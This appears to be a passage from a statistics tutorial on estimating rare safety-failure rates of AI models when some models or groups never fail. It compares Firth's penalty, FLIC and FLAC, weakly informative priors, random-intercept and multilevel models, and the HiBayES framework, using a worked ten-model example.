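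The very large advantage over ordinary dummies probably comes more from how the researchers averaged the effects than from the penalty. They left the event-free groups out of the marginal effects for the dummies. Multiplying those effects by the share of rows kept, as described earlier, would remove much of the error without any penalty, but the comparison did not include this correction. The simulations also did not test what happens when the method's main assumption fails, because every simulated group could have an event.

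The correlation between the predictor and the intercepts mainly determines which of the remaining methods does better. In the ten-model example this correlation is zero by design, because every model received 50 plain and 50 framed prompts. It could be large if evaluators sent more framed prompts to models they already suspected were unsafe.

### The civil war reanalysis

Cook and colleagues also reanalysed Fearon and Laitin's 2003 study of why civil wars began between 1945 and 1999. In the pooled and random-intercept models, higher income per person was associated with a lower risk of war. With fixed effects, the association was no longer statistically significant. Other researchers had attributed such results to the loss of countries that never had a civil war, but the association was also insignificant in the penalised model, which kept those countries. Cook and colleagues conclude that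 changes in a country's income do not affect its risk of civil war. This seems too strong, because an insignificant estimate is compatible with a modest effect.

The penalty changed the marginal effects more. The estimated effect of a war in the previous year on the probability of a new one was −0.068 with ordinary dummies and −0.035 with the penalty.

### Predictions that are too high

Firth's method typically predicts too many failures when failures are rare, as it did in the ten-model example, where the excess was 4.6. Ordinary maximum likelihood makes the predicted total match the observed one, but half of the weight that Firth's penalty adds consists of failures, which raises the predicted total. In simulations with ten predictors, 500 to 3,000 observations and event rates of 1% to 10%, Puhr and colleagues found that Firth's method overestimated the average event rate by up to 19.4%.

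Two proposed corrections make the predicted total of failures match the observed total again. The first, called FLIC, keeps all the penalised coefficients except the overall constant, which it re-estimates by ordinary maximum likelihood. In the ten-model example without framing, this lowers every model's log-odds by 0.15. The predicted total falls to 32, and model E's estimate falls from 0.50% to 0.43%. But model D's estimate falls from 16.3% to 14.4%, below its observed 16%. FLIC therefore offsets the extra failures predicted for the clean models mostly by lowering the predictions for the models that really failed.

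The second correction, FLAC, works in four steps:

1. Fit Firth's model and calculate each observation's leverage h.
2. Add two copies of each observation, one with the original verdict and one with the opposite verdict, each with weight h/2.
3. Add a predictor that equals 1 for the copies and 0 for the original data.
4. Fit the enlarged data by ordinary maximum likelihood, and use the fitted rates for the original data.

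The extra predictor accounts for the high failure rate among the copies. In the ten-model example, FLAC also predicts 32 failures, and it estimates 0.25% for E and 15.5% for D.

In the simulations, FLAC reduced the root mean squared error of individual predictions by up to 23.4% compared with Firth's method, and FLIC by up to 16.2%. Puhr and colleagues slightly prefer FLAC. Ridge regression usually predicted even better, but its confidence intervals were unreliable. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about clean groups, because separation occurred in at most 4 of the 1,000 data sets per scenario and the researchers excluded those data sets.

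### Reversed effects in very large data sets

Allison argues that bias depends on the number of events rather than their percentage, and suggests there may be a case for always using Firth's method. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives a strong counterexample, showing that the penalty can reverse the sign of an effect when both the outcome and a predictor are rare in a very large data set.

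One of his data sets contains 368,513 yearly observations of pairs of countries in which neither country imposed new sanctions, and 32 of these had a war. In another 26 observations, one country did impose new sanctions, and none of these had a war. Adding half a failure (war) and half a pass (no war) to the counts with and without new sanctions gives fitted war rates of about 1.9% and 0.009% respectively. The penalised coefficient for sanctions is 5.37, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 7.37, so sanctions appear to cause war even though there was no war in any observation with new sanctions.

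The same thing could happen with monitoring data from deployed AI models. Suppose older models fail in one of every 100,000 conversations, and a new model has no failures in its first 1,000. Firth's method with separate intercepts would estimate the new model's failure rate at 0.05%, 50 times the older models' rate. Even in the ten-model example, a model with no failures on only 10 prompts would get an estimate of 4.5%, higher than model C's 3.5%.

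### Weakly informative priors

Beiser-McGrath recommends replacing the Jeffreys prior with the default priors that Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) propose in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*. These are independent Cauchy distributions centred at zero, with much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The scale is 10 for the constant and 2.5 for the other coefficients, after rescaling the predictors. They chose 2.5 because predictors rarely change the log-odds by more than 5, which would move a probability from about 1% to 50%. The prior with this scale also resembles the likelihood from half a failure and half a pass, but it allows more extreme values.

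Gelman and colleagues tested these priors on polls from American presidential elections. In the 1964 survey, none of the 87 African American respondents preferred the Republican candidate, according to the account of the same example in *Regression and other stories* (2026). Ordinary regression gave a meaningless coefficient for that year, while the Cauchy prior gave a reasonable one and barely changed the estimates for other years. In the sanctions data, the Cauchy prior changed the coefficient from 5.37 to −0.01. The interval, −4.06 to 3.56, is appropriately wide because 26 observations contain almost no information about such a rare outcome.

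Beiser-McGrath warns in a footnote that, even with these priors, the reversal can return if the regression has a dummy for each category and no overall constant, which is how fixed-effects models are often written. In the monitoring example, a Cauchy prior with a scale of 10 on each intercept would put the new model's failure rate at about 0.01%, still ten times the older models' rate. Using an overall constant and a coefficient for the new model's difference from it avoids this, because the prior then favours no difference instead of a failure rate of one half.

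The prior's scale also affects the estimate. With separate Cauchy priors on the ten intercepts and no framing variable, E's most probable failure rate is 0.09% at a scale of 10 and 0.29% at a scale of 2.5, compared with 0.50% under the Jeffreys prior. E's 100 passes are too few to distinguish between these values. In *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017), Rainey argues that the Jeffreys prior often contains too much information, giving smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly sceptical priors. An analyst who reports a penalised rate for a clean model should therefore name the prior and show how the rate changes under at least one other.

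## Random-intercept models and what they do with groups that never failed

With a penalty, the analyst chooses how strongly to pull the intercepts of groups with no failures back from minus infinity. A random-intercept model estimates that strength from the groups' results. An AI model with no failures may well have a true failure rate close to zero if rates differ widely between AI models, but its true rate is probably close to the others' if rates are similar.

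A random-intercept model also lets an evaluator generalise to groups outside the data. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains this benefit for weapons testing, where random intercepts for test days let testers draw conclusions about performance beyond the few days they observed. An AI evaluator might similarly want to use results from ten models to predict those of an eleventh.

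### Averaging over the unknown intercept

Writing each intercept as α_g = μ + u_g, the model is

logit(p_gi) = μ + u_g + βx_gi, with u_g drawn from N(0, σ²)

The deviation u_g is unknown, so the likelihood averages over every value it could take, weighting each by its normal density φ:

L(μ, σ, β) = Π_g ∫ [Π_i p_gi^(y_gi) × (1 − p_gi)^(1 − y_gi)] φ(u; 0, σ²) du

Without the framing variable, a group with no failures in n trials contributes

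∫ [1 − p(μ + u)]^n φ(u; 0, σ²) du

where p(·) converts log-odds to a probability. This is the chance that a randomly drawn model passes all n prompts. In the conditional logit, the corresponding factor was always 1 and had no effect on the fit. Here it depends on μ and σ, so model E's clean record helps to estimate both.

Lowering μ always makes a clean record more likely, but raising σ does so only if a clean record would otherwise be unlikely. At μ = −4, where a typical model fails 1.8% of the time, the chance of passing all 100 prompts is 16% if all models are identical (σ = 0), 28% if σ = 1.5 and 36% if σ = 3. At μ = −7, where a typical model almost never fails, raising σ from 0 to 3 lowers the chance from 91% to about 71%.

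Clean groups therefore lower μ and usually raise σ. In the ten-model example, including the six clean models raised σ from 0.55 to 2.7 and lowered the median failure rate to 0.4%. But if every other model in an evaluation had failed exactly once in 100 prompts, adding one model with no failures would leave the estimate of σ at zero, because the results would still be consistent with a single shared rate.

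Unlike a fit with Firth's penalty, the maximum-likelihood fit also predicts the right number of failures. Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero makes the expected failures of the ten models add up to the observed 32, of which the six clean models account for about 1.5. The odds ratio for framing is about 3.4, much as in the fixed-effects model, because every model received the same mix of prompts. (The two can differ if evaluators send more framed prompts to models that are already less safe.)

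### The estimate for a clean model

Once the software has estimated μ and σ, it can estimate each model's deviation. For a clean model without the framing variable, the logarithm of the density of u is, apart from a constant,

−n ln(1 + e^(μ + u)) − u² / (2σ²)

The first term favours a low failure rate and the second favours a rate close to the typical one. Setting the derivative to zero gives −n p(μ + u) − u/σ² = 0, so the most probable deviation is

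u = −σ² × n × p(μ + u)

For a model with k failures, the equation is u = σ² × [k − n p(μ + u)], so u equals σ² times the difference between observed and expected failures.

Because u appears on both sides, solving for it takes trial and error. For n = 100, μ = −4 and σ = 1.5, σ²n is 225. At u = −1, the failure rate is 0.67% and the right-hand side is −1.51, which is too low. At u = −1.5, the rate is 0.41% and the right-hand side is −0.92, which is too high. The two sides are equal at u = −1.22, where the rate is 0.54%. Raising σ to 3 gives u = −2.07 and a rate of 0.23%.

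The table gives the estimated failure rate of a clean model at μ = −4, with the exact 95% upper bound for comparison.

| | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.51% |
| σ = 1.5 | 1.3% | 0.54% | 0.12% |
| σ = 3 | 0.85% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
| Exact upper bound | 25.9% | 2.95% | 0.30% |

A clean model's estimate thus depends heavily on how much the other models vary, which is hard to measure with few models. In the ten-model example, E's estimate is 0.14%, but the 95% profile-likelihood interval for σ runs from roughly 1.2 to 8. Refitting μ at each end of that interval would give E rates of about 0.6% and below 0.01%, respectively.

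The estimates are best guesses and the exact bound is an upper limit, so the two are not directly comparable. It is fairer to compare the bound with the failure rate that E has a 95% probability of being below, given μ and σ. At 100 prompts and μ = −4, this rate is 1.9% if σ = 1.5 and 1.3% if σ = 3. Both are lower than the exact bound of 2.95% because they use information from the other models. That information may be misleading if E is an unusual model, such as one from a new developer.

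In one cell of the table, shrinkage puts the estimate above the bound. At σ = 0.5, a model that passed all 1,000 prompts gets an estimated failure rate of 0.51%, but a model with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 less than 1% of the time. An analyst who sees this should suspect that σ is too small or that the model belongs to a different population.

Software may report the mean of the possible failure rates instead of the rate at the most probable u. The mean is higher because the possible rates extend much further above that rate than below it. For σ = 1.5 the mean is 0.65% instead of 0.54%, and for E in the ten-model fit it is 0.24% instead of 0.14%. The mean is better for predicting the number of failures.

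### Typical models and average rates

Converting μ into a probability gives the failure rate of a typical model, meaning one with u = 0. Half of all models have a higher rate and half have a lower one. The average rate over all models is

∫ p(μ + u) φ(u; 0, σ²) du

At μ = −4 and σ = 1.5, a typical model fails 1.8% of the time, and the average failure rate across models is 4.4%. The average is higher because, at these low rates, a step up in log-odds changes the probability more than an equal step down. A model one standard deviation above the typical model fails 7.6% of the time, which is 5.8 points more, while a model one standard deviation below fails 0.4% of the time, which is 1.4 points less. The worst tenth of models would produce about half of all failures.

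The effect of framing also differs between a typical model and the average across models. Suppose framing multiplies every model's odds of failure by 3.4. A typical model's failure rate then rises by 4.1 points, from 1.8% to 5.9%, while the average rises by 7.0 points, from 4.4% to 11.4%. The odds ratio calculated from the two averages is 2.8, although it is 3.4 for every individual model.

A safety report should give the average as its main figure, because the average determines how many harmful responses to expect. If some models handle far more traffic than others, the average should be weighted by traffic. The typical rate, labelled as the median, is a useful second figure for readers who want to know what most models are like. Mixed-model software prints the intercept μ, so an analyst who only converts that intercept to a probability will report the typical rate, perhaps without realising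 it.

In the ten-model example, the typical rate is 0.4% and the average over the fitted distribution is 4.5%. The average over the ten models tested is 3.2%, which can be calculated without a random-intercept model. The 4.5% is a prediction for new models, and it is higher than 3.2% because the fitted normal distribution includes some models much worse than any of the ten.

### How software calculates the integral

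The integral has no closed form, so software approximates it. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable u for each group and replaces the function inside the integral with a normal curve that has the same peak and curvature. It is fast and works well for large groups. At μ = −4 and σ = 3, it gives a 35.7% chance of passing all 100 prompts, compared with an exact value of 36.2%. It is less accurate for small groups. With two responses, it gives an 86.7% chance of no failures, compared with an exact value of 81.6%. An evaluation with a random intercept for each of 200 prompts would repeat such errors in every group, which can distort the estimates of σ and β.

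Adaptive quadrature evaluates the function at several points around each group's peak and takes a weighted sum of the results. With one point it is the same as Laplace. More points make it more accurate, and the analyst can add them until the estimates stop changing. Ordinary quadrature uses the same points for every group and can miss the peaks. With five points and σ = 2.7, neighbouring points are at least 3.7 log-odds apart, while the likelihood for model C has a width of about 0.6 and peaks between two points. R's *glmer* function uses Laplace by default and allows more points only for models with a single grouping factor, so it can't apply adaptive quadrature to data grouped by both model and prompt.

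Variational methods choose a simple distribution, often a separate normal for each unknown, and fit it as closely as possible to the true distribution of the unknowns given the data. They can handle very large data sets, but their intervals tend to be too narrow. For a model with no failures in 100 at μ = −4 and σ = 3, the best-fitting normal has a standard deviation of 1.52 in log-odds, while the true distribution has a standard deviation of 1.84.

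The true distribution for a clean model is far from normal. It falls steeply on one side and has a long tail on the other, because 100 passes rule out high failure rates but hardly distinguish between low ones. Intervals calculated as "estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error" do not account for this skew. In the same example, such an interval based on the Laplace approximation puts the one-sided 95% upper limit at 3.7%, nearly three times the correct 1.3%. The approximation can therefore be accurate for the integral and still give a poor interval for a clean model.

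Full Bayesian sampling draws thousands of joint values of μ, σ, β and every u, so the results for E also reflect the uncertainty about σ. It is the most reliable of these methods when failures are rare, but it is slow and the sampler can fail. Luettgau and colleagues run four independent chains in HiBayES, each with 2,000 warm-up draws followed by 2,000 to 4,000 draws for estimation. They check that the chains agree (a statistic called R-hat should be close to 1.00), that the draws contain as much information as a large enough number of independent draws, and that there are almost no divergences, which are signs that the sampler could not follow the shape of the distribution.

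Divergences are common in hierarchical models because the range of plausible u values shrinks as σ approaches zero, so a step size that suits a large σ is too big for a small one. HiBayES reduces them by writing u = σz and sampling z from a standard normal distribution, whose width doesn't depend on σ. This non-centred form is especially useful for groups with few or no failures, which provide little information about their own u.

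### When some models cannot fail

A normal distribution of intercepts has one peak and gives every model a nonzero failure rate. If six of the ten models cannot fail, their true intercepts are at minus infinity and no normal distribution fits. Maximizing the likelihood then stretches the distribution far enough to the left to make six models with no observed failures plausible, and because the normal distribution is symmetric, it also stretches to the right.

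Consequently, the models that never failed affect predictions about unsafe ones. The fit with μ = −5.5 and σ = 2.7 implies that about 6% of new models would fail more than 20% of the time and 2% would fail more than half the time, although the worst of the ten models failed only 16% of the time. These high predicted failure rates are also why the predicted average is 4.5%. The estimate of β is much less sensitive to the shape of the distribution when every model receives the same mix of prompts, because it then comes mostly from comparisons within models.

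Comparing the predicted and observed shares of models with no failures would not reveal the problem. The fitted normal distribution predicts that 55% of models will pass all 100 prompts, and 60% did. It also predicts that about 20% will fail once or twice. None of the ten models did, but with so few models, a gap like this would often occur by chance.

Success rates in AI evaluations can have two peaks. D'Oro and colleagues describe those of app-operating agents as heavily bimodal across configurations. An analyst with enough groups can check whether the conclusions change under the mixture model or the beta distribution described earlier. With only ten groups, looking for a filter or a scoring error is more useful.

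### HiBayES and its three examples

HiBayES is the most detailed application of these models to AI evaluation so far. Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate it on capability benchmarks, with correct answers coded as 1.

The first example estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model treats the two domains as draws from a common distribution. It estimates 47% correct for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). These estimates are close to the raw percentages because both domains have many questions. The overall estimate lies midway between the two domains, whereas the average over all questions, about 78% by these figures, is much closer to the reasoning score.

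The raw average is correct for a randomly chosen question from this collection, while the hierarchical estimate gives coding and reasoning equal weight. The two figures measure different things, so it is less accurate to say, as Luettgau and colleagues do, that the raw average overestimates overall performance. An analyst could also get an equally weighted figure by averaging the two domains' percentages. The larger problem is that two domains provide very little evidence about how much domains vary in general.

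The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, using intercepts for models, domains within models, and benchmarks within domains. Conventional t-tests had found GPT-4o better on DS-1000 (a coding benchmark) and BoolQ (a reading benchmark), and the hierarchical model found the same differences. On DS-1000, the hierarchical model's intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o.

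The third example is the most relevant to clean groups. It uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, and has 11,650 results from four language models, with about ten attempts per task at each setting. In most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Luettgau and colleagues therefore compared an ordinary hierarchical logistic model with a beta-binomial version, which lets success rates vary more than the logistic predictors imply:

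θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here p is the rate predicted by the logistic part, θ is the actual success rate for a given combination of task and settings, and a small φ pushes θ towards 0 or 1. The beta-binomial version had the best score on WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model will predict new data. In that version, more reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at all three difficulty levels, and o1's on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones.

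In a summary for the institute's website, Luettgau and colleagues write that HiBayES "effectively handled data from tasks that were either always or never solved". The better WAIC score supports this for the data set as a whole, but the paper does not separately check the estimates for tasks that no agent solved, for example by running more attempts and comparing the results with the predictions. It also includes no example of rare safety failures, so it provides only indirect evidence about models like E.

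Luettgau and colleagues recommend treating two language models as equivalent if one's 95% interval for the failure rate lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky for groups with no failures. Under a uniform prior, a model that has passed all ten of its prompts has an interval of about 0% to 24%, and a model with 50 failures in 1,000 has one of about 4% to 6.5%. The two would count as equivalent even though the first has barely been tested. A better approach is to calculate the distribution of the difference between the two failure rates and claim equivalence only if nearly all of it lies within a margin chosen in advance.

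### Priors on the spread

Bayesian sampling requires a prior for σ, and critics object that this makes the results subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that others can criticize a prior that is stated, and that evaluators usually know something about how a model will perform. They advise using mildly informative priors and running a prior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates data from the priors alone and judges whether the data look reasonable.

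A prior on σ can also prevent an estimate of exactly zero, which maximum likelihood often produces when there are few groups. An estimate of zero gives every group the same intercept and makes the standard errors too small. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, refitted its most complex model with Bayesian methods partly to avoid overconfidence from such boundary estimates. Its outcome was a continuous measure of agreement, but the same problem occurs with pass-fail data.

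The reply is persuasive only if the analyst checks the priors for each data set. HiBayES mostly uses half-normal priors on σ (the positive half of a normal distribution centred at zero), with scales between 0.1 and 1. Applying these priors to the ten-model example, without the framing variable and with a flat prior on μ, gives very different results.

| Prior on σ | Most probable σ | Model E (0 of 100) | Model D (16 of 100) |
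|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4% | 7% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6% | 14% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.7 | 0.3% | 15% |
| None (maximum likelihood) | 2.7 | 0.14% | 15% |

The prior with scale 0.1 is unsuitable here. It more than halves the estimated failure rate of the least safe model and gives a model with no failures an estimated rate of 2.4%. A prior predictive check would have revealed this problem. The median σ under that prior is 0.07, which at μ = −4 would put the failure rates of 95% of models between 1.6% and 2.1%, and few evaluators would expect AI models to be so alike. The same prior did little harm in the first HiBayES example, where thousands of questions determined each domain's estimate.

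HiBayES also gives the overall mean a normal prior centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This puts 95% of the prior probability on typical rates between 12% and 88%, which is reasonable for a capability benchmark but much too high for rare safety failures. An evaluator who expects failure rates around 1% should centre the prior near −4.6 and make it wider.

Accurate prior information can be very useful. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulated two models that differed in accuracy across three tasks, one of which had few questions. The bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −0.059 to 0.0097, which includes zero, so the bootstrap method did not detect the difference. A hierarchical beta-binomial model used prior information about the tasks to reduce the noise from the small task. But this is a single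 simulated example, and inaccurate prior information would have made the estimate worse.

Methods that don't use a prior also have problems when data are scarce. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals for the odds ratio based on Fisher's exact test were infinitely wide in 43.5% of cases with three questions and 17% with ten. Some bootstrap intervals were about 10^14 wide. It therefore seems better to use a prior on σ and, as with a penalty, to report a clean model's rate under at least one alternative. The exact bound needs no prior and should appear next to these estimates.

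### A comparison of four methods

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods. These are the ordinary confidence interval, which ignores the groups, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. The researchers compared the methods on question-and-answer benchmarks and one agent benchmark, and on the agent benchmark they also tested how the methods perform with less data.

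According to the abstract, the two methods that ignore the groups gave biased estimates that could lead evaluators to report nonexistent differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the groups, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The hierarchical models had less bias on the question-and-answer benchmarks and were the most stable on the agent benchmark. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

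The last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because shrinkage makes estimates stable by design. A method that always returned the prior would be perfectly stable but useless. Testing whether the estimates are also accurate would require simulated data with known effects or a comparison with much larger samples. The comparison also probably comes from the developers of the method it favours. The same work adds its models to the HiBayES package, and ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), a workshop programme, lists the HiBayES team among its contributors.

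The abstract mentions no test on groups without failures. Such a test would be informative because the ordinary interval and both bootstraps have zero width for these groups, while the hierarchical models give a nonzero estimate that depends on σ. A good test would simulate many AI models with known failure rates between 0.01% and 1%, then check how often each method's interval contains the true rate for those that had no failures.

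A bootstrap adapted to extreme rates would also be worth including. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an artificial individual to the data before resampling clusters, so that some of the samples include it. This keeps the interval from collapsing when no real individual has any failures. But like Firth's half-failure, the artificial individual is a kind of prior, and with few clusters it may largely determine the interval.

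### Is the extra complexity worthwhile?

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchical models take more work than a t-test, rating the implementation as moderately difficult and the quality control as demanding. A wrong prior or a failed sampler can also be hard for readers to notice. The HiBayES package automates the fitting and the standard checks, but using it still requires statistical judgement. According to its documentation, it is for people who have already explored their data and proposed candidate models.

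In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek fitted a hierarchical model with separate terms for agent ability and task difficulty, then added a beta-binomial component for excess variation between runs. On a mathematics benchmark and a tool-use benchmark, the addition fit the data much better but barely changed the ranking of agents (correlation of at least 0.995). However, standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which affected comparisons between pairs of agents. An evaluator who only wants a ranking could therefore use raw averages, but any claim that one agent is better than another should account for the extra variation.

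Hierarchical models can also estimate quantities that averages leave out. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use mixed models to estimate how difficult each benchmark item is and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. For safety data, a large variance between prompts would be a reason to write more prompts, while a large variance between repeats of the same prompt would be a reason to sample more responses to each.

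## Models within developers and prompts shared between models

So far, results have been grouped either by model or by prompt. Many evaluations have both groupings, and the models are also grouped by developer. An analyst has to decide which of these groupings get intercepts and whether those intercepts are fixed or random.

### Free intercepts for developers

If every model has a free intercept, free developer intercepts are redundant, because each model has only one developer.

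The analyst can instead give free intercepts to the developers only. Developer 4 then drops out because none of its three models failed. Models E, F and G stay in because each shares an intercept with a model that failed.

| Free intercepts for | Dropped | Models left | Risk difference, models left | Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | E to J | 4 | 8.0 points | 3.43 |
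| Each developer | H, I and J | 7 | 4.6 points | 3.24 |
| No groups | None | 10 | 3.2 points | 3.10 |

Developer intercepts keep more of the data but fit individual models badly. Models D and G, both from developer 3, get the same fitted failure rates of 4% on plain prompts and 12% on framed ones, but D failed on 10% and 22%, and G never failed. The usual standard errors are also unreliable because they don't account for differences between models from the same developer.

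### Why odds ratios shrink when groups are merged

The odds ratio falls from 3.43 to 3.10 as the groups get larger, even though every model received the same mix of prompts. The cause is non-collapsibility, which means the odds ratio for a merged group is generally not an average of the odds ratios in its parts, even when the parts all have the same odds ratio.

The fixed-effects fit from earlier shows this. It gives models A to D the same odds ratio of 3.40, but its fitted failure rates average 1.6% and 4.8% over all ten models, and the odds ratio between those averages is 3.10. Most of the drop comes from developer 3, where averaging D's fitted rates with G's zeros halves them, from 8.3% and 23.7% to about 4.2% and 11.8%. This reduces the odds by 52% for the lower rate and 57% for the higher one, so developer 3's odds ratio falls to 3.1.

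*Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) has an example with larger effects. A treatment multiplies the odds of an event by five in two equal groups of patients, raising the event rate from 50% to 83% in one and from 91% to 98% in the other. In the merged data, the rate rises from 70% to 91%, an odds ratio of only 4.1. The risk differences of 33 and 7 points, however, average to the 20-point difference in the merged data. In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) derive weights that make risk differences and risk ratios average to their merged values over any baseline groups, and show that no such general weights exist for odds ratios.

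The odds ratio shrinks more when the groups have very different baseline rates. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), the baseline rates are 18% and 62%, and an odds ratio of 2.72 in both groups becomes 2.2 after merging.

Analysts often compare an odds ratio before and after adding intercepts and attribute the change to confounding, which would be a mistake in the ten-model example. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), non-collapsibility moves an odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, whereas confounding can move it in any direction. Suppose framing has no effect, and D fails on 16% of prompts and E on 0.5%, whether framed or plain. If D receives 90 framed prompts and 10 plain ones, and E the reverse, confounding will make the pooled odds ratio about 8. Separate intercepts for D and E would correct this.

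Adding intercepts can also increase the standard error without weakening the evidence. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) notes that this apparent paradox once discouraged researchers from adjusting for covariates. In the ten-model example, the standard error of β is 0.41 in the pooled regression and 0.43 in the conditional logit. But the estimate of β is also larger, so its ratio to the standard error rises slightly, from 2.7 to 2.8.

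### Random intercepts for developers and models

A three-level model has responses within models and models within developers:

logit(p) = μ + v_developer + u_model + βx

Here v is drawn from N(0, τ²) and u from N(0, σ²). All of a developer's models share the same v, so their log-odds have a correlation of τ² / (τ² + σ²). With τ = 1 and σ = 1.5, the correlation is 0.31.

Without the framing variable, the most probable u for a model is σ² times the difference between its observed and expected failures, as before. The most probable v for a developer is τ² times the sum of these differences over its models. The estimate for a model with no failures therefore depends on the results of the developer's other models. The table gives estimated failure rates for three models that each passed 100 prompts, at μ = −4 and σ = 1.5.

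| Clean model | Developer's other models | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | D, with 16 failures | 0.54% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| E | C, with 3 failures, and F, with none | 0.54% | 0.43% | 0.36% |
| H | I and J, with none | 0.54% | 0.33% | 0.17% |

If developers differ widely (τ = 2), G's estimated rate is four times H's, although their own records are identical. This is reasonable if a developer's models resemble each other, but the analyst needs a good estimate of τ to know whether they do.

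### What four developers reveal about τ

Four developers are too few to estimate τ well. Even if we knew their true deviations exactly, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the standard deviation of those four numbers. We don't know them exactly, because we have only two or three models from each developer, and most of those models never failed.

The estimate is also often exactly zero. The analysis-of-variance method takes the variation between developers' averages, subtracts the amount that differences between individual models would produce by chance, and sets the estimate to zero if the result is negative. With ten models and four developers, this would happen in about 37% of evaluations if τ were half of σ, and in about 17% if τ and σ were equal, even if evaluators could measure each model's intercept without error. For the ten failure rates, the method gives a standard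 deviation of 2.4 percentage points between developers and 4.8 within them. But if D belonged to developer 4 and H to developer 3, the estimate between developers would be zero.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show how having few groups makes the standard deviation between them harder to estimate. They fitted a random-intercept logistic model to 29,923 task attempts by AI agents. Each agent combined a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The estimated standard deviations were almost the same for models and scaffolds, at 0.78 and 0.79 in log-odds, but the 95% interval was much wider for the 13 scaffolds (0.06 to 1.74) than for the 54 models (0.52 to 1.07). Most scaffolds also appeared on only one benchmark, which made their effects harder to separate from the benchmark's.

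A Bayesian fit avoids estimates of zero, but with four developers the prior largely determines the answer. Hardy and colleagues used the default prior in their software, half of a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5, which has a median of 1.9. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5, which is within the range used in HiBayES, has a median of 0.34. The first prior would tend to give results like those in the right-hand column of the table, while the second would give results closer to those in the column for τ = 0.

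### Free developer intercepts with random model intercepts

A compromise avoids estimating τ by leaving the developer intercepts free and treating only the models as random:

logit(p) = γ_developer + u_model + βx

Unlike a free intercept for every model, this keeps E, F and G in the likelihood and lets the analyst estimate the effect of anything that differs between one developer's models, such as size. A comparison of large and small models then adjusts for everything that a developer's models have in common. However, the analyst can't estimate the effect of anything constant within a developer, such as its safety policy, or predict the failure rate of a model from a new developer.

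Separation also recurs, sending Developer 4's intercept to minus infinity, so its three models contribute nothing to the estimates of β or σ. The estimate of σ then comes from only seven models, and three free intercepts absorb some of the variation between them.

A normal prior on the developer intercepts would keep developer 4's intercept finite, but it would also turn the compromise back into the three-level model, with a τ that the analyst chooses instead of estimating. This seems the most honest approach with four developers, provided the analyst reports results for at least two values of τ.

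### An intercept for each prompt

When models answer the same prompts, the model also needs an intercept for each prompt:

logit(p) = μ + v_developer + u_model + w_prompt + βx

with w drawn from N(0, ω²). This term would be useless in the ten-model example, where each prompt gets one response and nothing distinguishes a difficult prompt from bad luck. Suppose instead that all ten models answered the same 100 prompts, half of them plain and half framed, and again failed 32 times.

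Free prompt intercepts would work badly here. At most 32 prompts could have any failures, so at least 68 would drop out. Each prompt is also either plain or framed, so its intercept would absorb the effect of framing. Random intercepts avoid both problems but make the calculation harder. In a nested model, the likelihood is a product of separate integrals, one for each developer. Here all the models share every prompt, so the likelihood is a single integral over 114 unknowns (100 prompts, ten models and four developers). Software therefore uses the Laplace approximation or sampling for crossed data.

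The shared prompts also limit how precisely the evaluation can measure framing. With the prompt standard deviation of 1.92 from *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, differences between prompts alone would give β a standard error of 1.92 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.38. The 95% interval for the odds ratio would extend by a factor of at least 2.1 in each direction, however many models answered the prompts. Sending each request in both plain and framed form would remove most of this error, because the request's difficulty would affect both versions.

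### Clustered standard errors and few clusters

Instead of adding intercepts, an analyst can use the clustered standard errors mentioned earlier. For an average score s̄ over n results, the formula that Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed for language-model evaluations in 2024 is essentially

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²]

The inner sum adds up the deviations within cluster c. These deviations mostly cancel if the results are unrelated, but they accumulate and increase the standard error if the results tend to fall on the same side of the average.

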